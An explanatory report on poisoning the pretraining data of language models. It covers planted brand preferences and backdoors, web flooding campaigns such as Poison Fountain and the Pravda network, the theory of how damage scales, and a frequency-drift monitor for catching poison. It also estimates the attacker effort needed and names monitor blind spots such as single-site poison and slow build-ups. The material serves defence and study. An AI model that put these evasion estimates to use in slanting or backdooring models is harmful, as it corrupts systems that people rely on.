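| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

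Before post-training, every amount of poison moved every model in the intended direction. With 0.1% poison, the largest model preferred the promoted name 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. The effect levels off at around 20 percentage points, after which ten times as much poison adds little. These figures don't measure how often a model would recommend Citroën to a user.

The results in the 0.001% and 0.01% columns are odd if the poisoned share is what matters. At 0.001%, the effect grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, although the share is the same for all five models.

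### The same results, counted in tokens

Graf and colleagues state the amount of poison only as a share. But they trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens follows directly:

poisoned tokens = 40 × parameters × poisoned share.

The 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, so 0.01% poisoning is 260,000 poisoned tokens. The largest model trained on 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000. The table below lists all fifteen results from before post-training in order of poisoned tokens. This recalculation is not in the paper by Graf and colleagues.

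| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poisoned share | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 0.001% | +4.7 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 0.01% | +15.1 |
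| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 |
| 10.4 million | 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 |
| 28.4 million | 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 |

The shift rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, whatever the size of the corpus. The rank correlation between the two is 0.97, where 1 means they put the results in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation between the shift and the poisoned share of the corpus is 0.89.

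The table contains four pairs of results with similar numbers of poisoned tokens but a tenfold difference in share. In the pair near 270,000 tokens, the model with the lower share shifted slightly more, by 11.1 points against 9.5. In the other three pairs, the model with the higher share shifted more, by only 1.0 and 1.4 points in two of them but by 4.8 in the third. That third pair is the worst fit in the table. It compares the largest model, with 520,000 poisoned tokens, to the 150-million-parameter model, with 600,000, and 15% more poison seems too little to explain the gap.

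These results suggest that belief manipulation, like a simple backdoor, depends more on the amount of poison than on its share of the corpus. That would be a little surprising, since a larger corpus also contains more ordinary text about Boeing to outweigh a planted opinion. The result is useful because Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors in their pretraining runs.

It isn't proof, because the models grew along with the corpus, and larger models' better sample efficiency could be hiding an effect of the poison's share of the corpus. The effect also levels off at about 20 points, so any two large doses will look alike. Each figure is an average over only three pairs of rivals. A proper test would keep the model and the number of poisoned tokens fixed and vary the amount of clean text, preferably with doses well below the level where the effect flattens.

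In a corpus as large as the Olmo 3 mix (5.93 trillion tokens), an attacker would have to post far more comments if poisoning takes a fixed share of the corpus than if it takes a fixed number of tokens. A share of 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or 590,000 comments of 100 tokens each. If each comment has a 4% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post about 15 million. If 520,000 tokens were enough in a corpus of any size, 5,200 included comments would do, and the attacker would have to post about 130,000, which is still a large spam campaign but far more feasible. Either figure could be much too low if moderators delete most of the comments.

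### Larger models lost most of the effect

Post-training weakened the planted preference in every model, most of all in the two largest. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14% (down from 19.0 points to 2.6).

After post-training, extra poison also made little difference to the largest model. Its shift was 2.3 points with 0.001% of the corpus poisoned, 3.3 with 0.01% and 2.6 with 0.1%. With only three pairs of rivals, differences this small could be noise.

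The planted comments in these tests imitated a conversation, with labels for the user and the assistant. Such labels would be easy to filter out, so the researchers also tested comments without them. Before post-training, the unlabelled comments worked about as well, with shifts of 17 to 20 points at every model size. After post-training, the largest model showed no effect (a shift of −0.3 points). A filter that looks only for conversation labels would miss a lot of poison, though in this experiment the effect of unlabelled comments faded most completely.

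This finding may be compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, who report that belief manipulation at 0.1% measurably persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 planted beliefs and asked whether any difference remained, and with that many beliefs a shift of two or three points could show up reliably. Graf and colleagues asked how much of the original shift remained, and found little. The experiments also used different corpora and post-training data, so model size alone can't explain the difference in results.

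It is uncertain why larger models lost more of the slant. They may learn more from each fine-tuning example, just as they seem to learn more from each poisoned one, so that clean conversations overwrite more of what they learned from the poison. If larger models continue to lose more, commercial models would be fairly safe from this kind of slant, but 1.3 billion parameters is very small for a commercial model. Post-training also doesn't weaken every kind of poison. The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues grew stronger when they trained their agents on command-line work, whereas fine-tuning on general conversations gives a model no similar practice in preferring Citroën to Renault.

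## Campaigns that flood the web with bad text, and how model quality falls as the share rises

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted text to instil one chosen behaviour or belief. Some real campaigns instead publish bad text in bulk, hoping that models will learn from it. Poison Fountain's organisers want to make AI models worse in general, while the Pravda network's operators appear to want chatbots to repeat Russian propaganda.

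### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to bad training data, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and the organisers promise an almost endless supply. On their website, they say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

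It is unclear who the project's members are. An unnamed insider told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies, but Landymore offers no other support for this. He also gives no evidence that the project has harmed a model. He writes that it remains to be seen how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the data.

Only a limited amount of a website's endless bad text reaches a training corpus, because crawlers save only part of a site and filters discard more. Programmers also publish plenty of faulty code by mistake, so the planted bugs would have to add noticeably to those already there to have an effect.

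Crawler traps such as Nepenthes and iocaine also produce endless nonsense, but their main purpose is to make scraping too expensive, as Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It has published millions of items, but few people seem to read them. One Pravda site gets under 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. This fits the theory of the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, that the network is aimed at AI models more than at people. The project's researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

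NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested the theory in an audit published in March 2025 by asking ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) then replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

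Only narrow prompts led to Pravda citations. The answer counts in this table follow from the study's design, which had 32 answers to each prompt.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Written to match obscure Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| Broad claims that news outlets had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

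Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for a detail only Pravda sites mention will find those sites. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

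These criticisms make the 33% figure hard to interpret, but the reply is also a small study. All the answers date from one day in April 2025. Repeating a prompt added little information, because a chatbot's repeated answers rarely differed in whether they cited Pravda. The 96 answers to broad prompts are therefore closer to three observations per chatbot than to 96 independent ones.

Deliberate flooding can also fill data voids. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. This is reasonable evidence that the operators don't intend to exploit voids, but such broad translation will fill some anyway, and a user who asks about one of those topics gets the same answer as if the operators had targeted it.

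In an informal check later in 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot and also found little sign of the network. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

### Learned in training or fetched at answer time

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during training, or from web pages that its software finds when a user asks a question and adds to the prompt. Only the first is data poisoning. False claims picked up through search can take effect within hours, but a developer can stop them by blocking the site.

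News coverage often confuses poisoned training data with false text that chatbots retrieve from the web. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but the NewsGuard statement Meduza quotes is about the chatbots' "retrieved data". Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search, because developers don't train and release a new model in a day.

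AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. That claim probably also came from a search.

Neither audit of the Pravda network could separate the effects of training from those of search, because both tested finished chatbots that could search the web. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, but a false answer without one could come from training, another website or hallucination. Most of the 21 false answers that Alyukov and colleagues recorded apparently didn't rely on a Pravda link, so the data-void explanation doesn't fully account for them.

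### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched training data directly for the network's text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's total grew much faster, so most of its articles never reached the archive.

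The 40,000 pages are spread over many monthly archives. Even if all of them were in a single archive of 2.14 billion pages, they would make up about 0.002% of it. If they passed Dolma 3's filters at the average rate of 5.5%, about 2,200 would remain.

The lab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, had learned such text. It gave the model the opening of a known article, with no access to web search, and checked whether the model produced the rest.

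| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article claiming the US ran biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Russian Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages saved without their text | No |
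| Chinese state television press release, circulated through Glassbridge | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable |

The Glassbridge articles load through scripts, so Common Crawl missed their text just as it misses most advertisements. The Pravda articles couldn't be tested because most appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

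DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that getting into Common Crawl doesn't guarantee getting into a model. That fits what we know about filtering, but the test can't distinguish text that Meta removed from text that the model was trained on once and didn't memorise. A model can also learn a claim without being able to reproduce the article. The RT result may be due in large part to repeated copies of a single text.

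The lab's evidence doesn't yet support its claim that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. The lab cites the experiment in which 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, but Pravda articles have no trigger, and their claims have to compete with other text about the same events. The worry is more plausible for subjects and languages with little other coverage, where the network's share of the relevant text would be much higher than 0.002%.

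### Measuring the damage to ordinary text

A campaign to make a model worse in general must reduce its quality on text unrelated to the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this damage grows with the poisoned share of tokens. They trained OLMo-style models in five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on C4 web text with poisoned documents inserted at random.

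The poisoned documents imitated chats in which the user's message contained a trigger. In one set of runs the assistant replied with random characters, and in the other it replied with a French translation of an English text. For each poisoned model the researchers trained a clean one of the same size on the same number of tokens. They then compared the two on clean text:

Δ = perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model − 1.

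If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 21, for example, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. The researchers used larger poisoned shares than most backdoor studies, because they were looking for damage to ordinary text. They found that a power law fits the results well:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

Here ε is the poisoned share of tokens, C sets the overall amount of damage, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage changes with the share.

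The value of a was close to 1 early in training. It then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models.

Part of that increase may come from longer training. Halder and colleagues used a formula to set the training length. It gives about 20 billion tokens for their largest model, but they list 39.9 billion. For the next largest model, the formula matches the listed figure of 16.5 billion.

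### What the exponent means for a filter

If a filter cuts the poisoned share to a tenth, the damage falls by a factor of 10^a, which is 100 when a is 2, 10 when a is 1, and about 3.2 when a is 0.5. The next table applies this to a hypothetical model whose perplexity rises by 10% when 1% of its training tokens are poisoned.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Damage if a = 2 | Damage if a = 1 | Damage if a = 0.5 |
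|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

With an exponent of 2, a filter that removes 90% of the poison prevents 99% of the damage. With an exponent of 0.5, the same filter prevents only about 68%. The 0.5 comes from a simplified mathematical model in the same paper rather than a fit to a language model, although the smaller language models did have exponents below 1.

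### Why smooth training would give an exponent of 2

Training lowers a model's loss, its average prediction error. The loss on clean text is like a valley, with a model trained only on clean text at the bottom. A small amount of poison moves the model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to the poisoned share. The valley is almost flat near the bottom, and the loss rises with the square of the distance, so a tenth as much poison moves the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much loss.

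A model with only one parameter, θ, shows the calculation. Suppose its loss on clean text is θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and its loss on poisoned text is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × θ² + ε × (θ − 1)².

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the loss on clean text is ε². With 1% poison, the parameter moves by 0.01 and the clean loss rises by 0.0001. Halder and colleagues prove that the rise in clean loss is normally proportional to the square of the poison share for any number of parameters, provided the loss is smooth and clean training has reached a proper minimum. For small changes, Δ is about equal to the rise in loss, so it also grows with the square of the share.

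Training usually stops before the model reaches the minimum of its loss. Where the loss still slopes, a small shift in the parameters changes the loss in proportion to the size of the shift, which gives an exponent of 1. But an exact fractional power, such as 1.3, can't come from a smooth loss however long training lasts, because expanding a smooth function around a point gives only whole-number powers.

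Halder and colleagues suggest that the fractions arise because language contains so many rare patterns. A model learns common patterns quickly, but when training stops it has learned many rare ones only weakly, and there the poison can move it furthest. They suppose that after a training time T, the clean error still to be removed shrinks as T^(−β), while the poison's influence grows as T^γ. At the point where the two effects balance, the exponent is

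a = 2β/(β + γ).

They assume that β is larger than γ, which puts a between 1 and 2. That fits the larger models.

They also solved a simpler model exactly, a form of linear regression in which rare examples carry much of the information. When each feature had only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one could overwhelm them, and the exponent was 0.5 for one choice of settings. Having plenty of clean examples per feature diluted the poison and raised the exponent to 1. Simulations matched both values.

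It is less certain that this explains the language models. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link depends on assumptions they haven't verified, and that the fitted law may fail at very small shares. A fit over a limited range can also give a fractional exponent when the underlying curve is smooth. For example, the curve ε + 10ε² rises from 0.011 to 0.2 as the share goes from 1% to 10%, and a power law drawn through those two points has an exponent of about 1.26.

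The low exponents in the smaller models are harder to explain. The proposed formula is a sum of terms in ε and a term in ε², so if all the terms are positive, the apparent exponent can't fall below 1 at any fixed training time. The paper gets an exponent of 0 by comparing smaller shares at longer training times, but the experiments compared different shares at the same training time.

Every poisoned document contained the trigger, so the models could learn to treat poisoned text separately from ordinary text. Faulty code or propaganda without a trigger might do more damage at the same share of the training data, because nothing marks it as different.

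### Why dilution stops a flood but not a backdoor

Poisoning 1% of a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix would take about 59 billion tokens, or 119 million documents of 500 tokens each. At Dolma 3's average survival rate, crawlers would need to save about 2.2 billion poisoned pages, about as many as a monthly Common Crawl archive contains. The 40,000 Pravda pages are about 0.002% of that number.

The experiments by Halder and colleagues don't prove that the share is what matters for general damage. For each model they kept the number of training tokens fixed, so the poisoned share and the poisoned count rose together. The argument for the share comes from the way training works. The loss on the mixture is

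(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poisoned loss,

which contains the share but not the count. If a developer doubles both the clean and the poisoned text, the lowest point of this mixture stays where it was. If only the clean text doubles, the share halves and the lowest point moves back towards the clean model. The model's errors on ordinary text therefore depend mainly on the balance between good and bad text, once there is enough of both to learn from.

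A backdoor escapes this dilution because the clean text says almost nothing about its trigger. What matters is the makeup of the documents that contain the phrase:

poisoned fraction for a phrase = poisoned documents containing it ÷ all documents containing it.

If a trigger appears in 250 poisoned documents and nowhere else, 100% of the documents containing it are poisoned, however much clean text the developer adds. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern, so the near-constant count of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found makes sense for a narrow backdoor. If the trigger phrase also appears in a million clean documents, the poisoned fraction is about 0.025%, and it roughly halves when the clean corpus doubles.

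Belief manipulation should fall between these cases. However, the slant that Graf and colleagues planted tracked the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share of the training data, even for companies as widely discussed as Boeing.

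## How n-gram frequency drift detection works

An n-gram's frequency drift is the change in how often it occurs from one snapshot to the next. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so its count jumps when poisoned documents enter a snapshot. A developer could look for such jumps before training by counting the n-grams in each new snapshot and comparing the counts with earlier ones.

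A frequency monitor, meaning software that looks for unusual drift, would work in eight steps:

1. Normalise the text and split it into tokens.
2. Count every n-gram by occurrences, by documents and by domains.
3. Adjust the counts for the snapshot's size and mix of sources.
4. Score each n-gram's change.
5. Set the alarm threshold high enough for the number of n-grams tested.
6. Group flagged n-grams that come from the same text.
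7. Trace each group to its pages.
8. Keep those pages out of training until someone has reviewed them.

The counting has to come after deduplication within the new snapshot but before deduplication against earlier months.

The parts of n-gram frequency drift detection are all standard, but nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a pretraining corpus. For now, estimates of its performance come from calculation.

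### Why one distance for the whole corpus isn't enough

It would be simpler to compute a single number for how far a snapshot has moved from the previous one. A common choice is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all n-grams of |new frequency − old frequency|.

An n-gram's frequency is its share of all n-grams in the snapshot. The distance is 0 if the two snapshots have identical frequencies and 1 if they have no n-grams in common.

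Suppose someone replaces a share ε of the text with poison and the rest keeps its old frequencies. Then, for every n-gram,

new frequency = (1 − ε) × old frequency + ε × frequency in the poisoned text.

Subtracting the old frequency leaves ε × (frequency in the poisoned text − old frequency). Adding this up over all n-grams gives

distance = ε × (distance between the poisoned text and the old text) ≤ ε.

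However unusual the poisoned text is, the distance it moves the corpus's n-gram distribution is at most its share of the corpus. In the largest model tested by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 poisoned tokens out of 260 billion were enough to create a backdoor, so the distance was at most 0.0000016.

Chance alone produces a much larger distance. If two corpora of N tokens are random samples from the same source, the expected distance between their single-token frequencies is about

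(sum of the square roots of the frequencies) ÷ √(π × N).

The chance distance is about 0.0002 for 260 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. That is more than 100 times the most the poison could add. The chance distance is even larger for longer n-grams because there are far more distinct ones.

Web snapshots also change when nobody has poisoned them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compared different years of text in three training corpora built from Common Crawl. The mix of tokens, topics and parts of speech moved further from the first year almost every year. The paper also tracked the average position of each year's documents in a numerical map of meaning. Within a single corpus, that average eventually moved about as far as the 2013 gap between two corpora that different teams had filtered.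 The paper measured change by year, so the normal change between consecutive monthly crawls remains unknown, but a distance of 0.0000016 would be too small to distinguish from it.

The same 420,000 tokens could multiply the count of one rare phrase many times over. The monitor therefore has to test each n-gram separately.

### What to count

Normalising means removing trivial differences, such as those in capitalisation, spacing or the encoding of accented letters, so that variants of a phrase count together. Too much normalising can hide real changes. For example, replacing every number with the same placeholder would hide a surge in one particular number. The developer also has to use the same tokeniser for every snapshot, because a different one would split the same sentence into different n-grams.

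The choice of n is a compromise. Single words and short phrases have high normal counts that can hide a small addition. Long n-grams rarely recur by chance, so their normal counts are near zero, but changing one word breaks the match. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) measured how long a run of the tokens immediately before each token in human-written text also occurred in a separate corpus of 360 billion tokens. The median was six tokens, so most sequences in ordinary writing beyond about that length are new to a corpus of that size. A monitor could count several lengths, perhaps from one to eight tokens, though each added length requires more computing resources.

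Drift detection needs three counts for each n-gram: its occurrences, the documents that contain it, and the distinct domains that contain it. A page that repeats a phrase fifty times adds fifty occurrences but only one document. A shop that puts a new slogan in its page footer adds one document per page but only one domain, so the domain count keeps the slogan from looking like a change across the web.

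Counting registered domains is better than counting hosts, because an owner can create many hosts under one domain. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive has 40.2 million hosts on 33.1 million registered domains. But a blogging platform with thousands of independent writers may count as a single domain.

### Adjusting for size and source mix

Snapshots vary in size, and how much they vary depends on the measure. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.61 billion pages and 468 TiB of content, and *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.29 billion pages and 378 TiB. The number of pages fell by 12% and the total content by 19%, but the compressed files of extracted text shrank by only 9%.

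Take a phrase that occurred 10,000 times in October and stayed equally common per unit of text. It would occur about 9,080 times in November. A monitor that adjusted for total content would expect about 8,080 and register a rise of 12% that never happened. The correct measure of size is the number of n-grams the software actually counted in each snapshot:

expected new count = old count × (n-grams in the new snapshot ÷ n-grams in the old snapshot).

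The mix of sources can change even when the size doesn't. Suppose a gardening phrase occurs 50 times per million tokens in forums and nowhere else. If forums grow from 1% to 2% of the snapshot, the phrase's overall frequency doubles from 0.5 to 1 per million, although gardeners are using it no more than before. The remedy is to measure the frequency within each kind of source and combine the results with fixed weights:

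adjusted frequency = sum over sources of (fixed weight × frequency within the source).

With the weight for forums held at 1%, the adjusted frequency stays at 0.5 per million.

Thomas and colleagues describe a real change of this kind from 2017, when Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in one of the three training corpora and tripled in the other two, and the topics in all three changed more sharply than in any other year.

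The share of newly discovered addresses also varies. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 479 million new addresses among 2.10 billion pages, or 23%. In August the share was about a third. A monitor could treat new and revisited pages as separate sources, because new wording on a revisited page means that somebody edited it since the last visit, while the text on a newly discovered page may be ten years old.

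### Scoring one n-gram

The standard score for this kind of comparison comes from Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*. It weighs two explanations of a pair of counts, one in which the n-gram has the same underlying frequency in both texts and one in which each text has its own. The score, G², is twice the natural logarithm of how much more probable the counts are under the second explanation. For an n-gram that makes up a tiny part of each snapshot, it simplifies to

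G² = 2 × [k₁ × ln(k₁/E₁) + k₂ × ln(k₂/E₂)].

Here k₁ and k₂ are the old and new counts. E₁ and E₂ are the counts we would expect if the total were divided between the snapshots in proportion to their sizes. A count of zero contributes nothing.

If an n-gram's underlying frequency hasn't changed, G² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 36 in about two of every billion tests. Half of those are drops in the measured frequency, so a monitor that looks only for rises would raise about one false alarm per billion tests.

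The table shows the score for 250 added occurrences in two snapshots of equal size, where E₁ and E₂ are both the average of the two counts.

| Old count | New count | Expected in each | G² | Above 36? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 125 | 347 | Yes |
| 740 | 990 | 865 | 36 | Just |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,250 | 1,000,125 | 0.03 | No |

For a new phrase, only one term remains, and G² = 2 × 250 × ln 2 ≈ 347. When the old count b is larger than the addition, a good approximation is

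G² ≈ 250² ÷ (2b + 250).

Setting this equal to 36 gives b ≈ 743, so 250 extra occurrences stand out only if the phrase previously occurred about 740 times or fewer. For a phrase with a million occurrences, adding 250 is a far smaller change than the normal variation between two random samples.

Dunning introduced the score because the usual methods, which assume that counts follow a normal distribution, fail for rare words. If a word is expected to occur 0.01 times in a 100-word passage, the chance of finding it at least once is about 1%, but the normal approximation gives about 3 in 10²³. Software that relied on that approximation would flag many harmless phrases. This matters because words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20 to 30% of typical English newswire text, according to Dunning.

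G² becomes less accurate at the lowest counts. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* compares it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. A phrase that goes from 0 to 26 occurrences has a G² of 36, which implies that the chance of such an increase happening at random is about one in a billion. But if each occurrence was equally likely to fall in either snapshot, the chance that all 26 fell in the new one is 1/2²⁶, or about 15 in a billion. That chance only drops below one in a billion at 30 occurrences.

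At very high counts, even trivial changes are statistically significant. A phrase that goes from 1 billion to 1.0003 billion occurrences has a G² of 45. The monitor should therefore also require a minimum percentage rise, such as 10%. Corpus linguists already measure both significance and effect size, for example with the *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator* from UCREL at Lancaster University.

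### Why real counts are less tidy

These calculations assume that every position in the text has the same small chance of starting the n-gram, whatever the other positions contain. The count of a rare n-gram then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Dunning acknowledges that this isn't really true of language, because neighbouring words depend on each other and word frequencies change with the topic. For example, a page that mentions an unusual surname once will probably mention it again.

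Paquot and Bestgen similarly criticize research that uses these scores to find a text's characteristic words, because scores computed from total counts don't reflect how much usage varies within each corpus. Some researchers therefore combine the scores with measures of how widely a word is spread across a corpus.

The 740 limit is optimistic because occurrences of a phrase can cluster. If they come in groups of ten, 250 occurrences are only 25 independent events. The variance is then ten times what the Poisson distribution predicts, and the score should be a tenth as large. Even a phrase that went from 0 to 250 would then score about 35, just below the threshold. Counting documents instead of occurrences removes repetition within a page, and counting domains removes repetition within a website.

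A phrase's underlying frequency can also vary from month to month. If it typically varies by 10%, the limit becomes the value of b that solves

250 = 6 × √(2b + 250 + 2 × (0.1b)²),

where 6 is the square root of the threshold. The answer is about 230. At higher normal counts, 250 additional occurrences could easily be an ordinary good month for the phrase.

### Correcting for billions of tests

One chance alarm in a billion tests sounds negligible, but a snapshot has billions of n-grams. Suppose each snapshot contains 2 trillion tokens. Most distinct n-grams occur only a few times, and those can't trigger an alarm because it takes at least 30 occurrences. Across two snapshots, the number of distinct n-grams of a given length that occur 30 times or more is at most

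4 trillion ÷ 30 ≈ 130 billion.

At a threshold of 36, that could mean 130 chance alarms a month. Raising the threshold to 45 reduces this to about one. It also lowers the limit on the old count from about 740 to about 570, so the correction reduces sensitivity only slightly. Overlapping n-grams tend to rise together, but this doesn't change the expected number of chance alarms.

The correction addresses only false alarms caused by chance, but most alarms are likely to come from phrases that really did become more common for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

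### Innocent surges

A news event, a new phone, a film title or a change in the law puts the same names on thousands of websites within days. Changes in how people write also make some expressions more common. Thomas and colleagues tracked "delve", "rich tapestry" and two other expressions common in AI-written text, and found that their frequency rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

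The crawler's operator can also cause surges. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off files from 1 MiB to 5 MiB, so text near the end of very long pages began to enter the archive.

An experiment in July 2026 had a more concentrated effect. *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that Common Crawl added llms.txt files, in which websites describe themselves for language models, to its crawl, trying about 6.6 million addresses and obtaining 584,107 documents. A plugin had produced two thirds of these, according to the report. Any sentence that the plugin put into every file would have appeared in about 390,000 documents, most of them on different hosts, so counting domains instead of documents would not have removed the surge. A few of the files contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions to an AI system, so discarding such a surge without inspecting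 it would be unwise.

The next table scores five hypothetical phrases, all absent from the previous snapshot.

| Cause of the surge | Documents | Domains | G² by documents | G² by domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New footer on a large website | 40,000 | 1 | 55,000 | 1.4 |
| Update to a popular plugin | 40,000 | 20,000 | 55,000 | 28,000 |
| News story | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 4,200 |
| Poison on many websites | 250 | 200 | 347 | 277 |
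| Poison on one website | 250 | 1 | 347 | 1.4 |

The poisoned phrases have some of the lowest G² scores, so reviewers working down from the highest would spend weeks on footers and news before reaching them. Counting the domains each phrase appears on helps with the footer, but it also removes poison confined to one website. Surges on a single site therefore need a separate list, where one quick review can cover the whole site.

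*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that poisoned text to change the meanings that language software assigns to words, and discusses monitoring word frequencies as a defence. It notes that the frequencies of common words are stable enough to monitor, but that new words surge naturally. This is a problem for monitoring with G², which is most sensitive to new phrases, where innocent surges are also most frequent.

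### Longer baselines and slow increases

Comparing a snapshot with a whole year of earlier ones gives a more certain estimate of each phrase's normal count. Under the Poisson assumption, this raises the highest normal count at which 250 added occurrences can still be detected from about 740 to about 1,500. More importantly, the monitor can measure how much each phrase normally varies. For example, mentions of Christmas trees rise every December, and a monitor with several years of data can compare December with earlier Decembers.

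*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applies a long baseline to the abstracts of research papers. The researchers projected each word's trend from 2000 to 2022 forward, then compared the projection with its actual frequency in 2024 and 2025. They used two measures:

gap = actual frequency − expected frequency

ratio = actual frequency ÷ expected frequency.

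A large gap shows changes in common words, and a large ratio shows changes in rare ones. The researchers also calculated both measures for every year from 2005. Checking earlier years would also help a monitor, because surges with no known cause give a rough idea of its false-alarm rate.

A long baseline also makes it possible to detect a slow build-up. Suppose a phrase normally occurs 100 times a month and poisoned pages add 25 occurrences to every snapshot. The rise from 100 to 125 has a G² of only 2.8, and after that the count is the same each month, so a comparison of consecutive snapshots never raises an alarm. A cumulative score adds up small excesses. Each month it takes

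z = (count − normal count) ÷ √(normal count),

which is 2.5 here, and updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 1).

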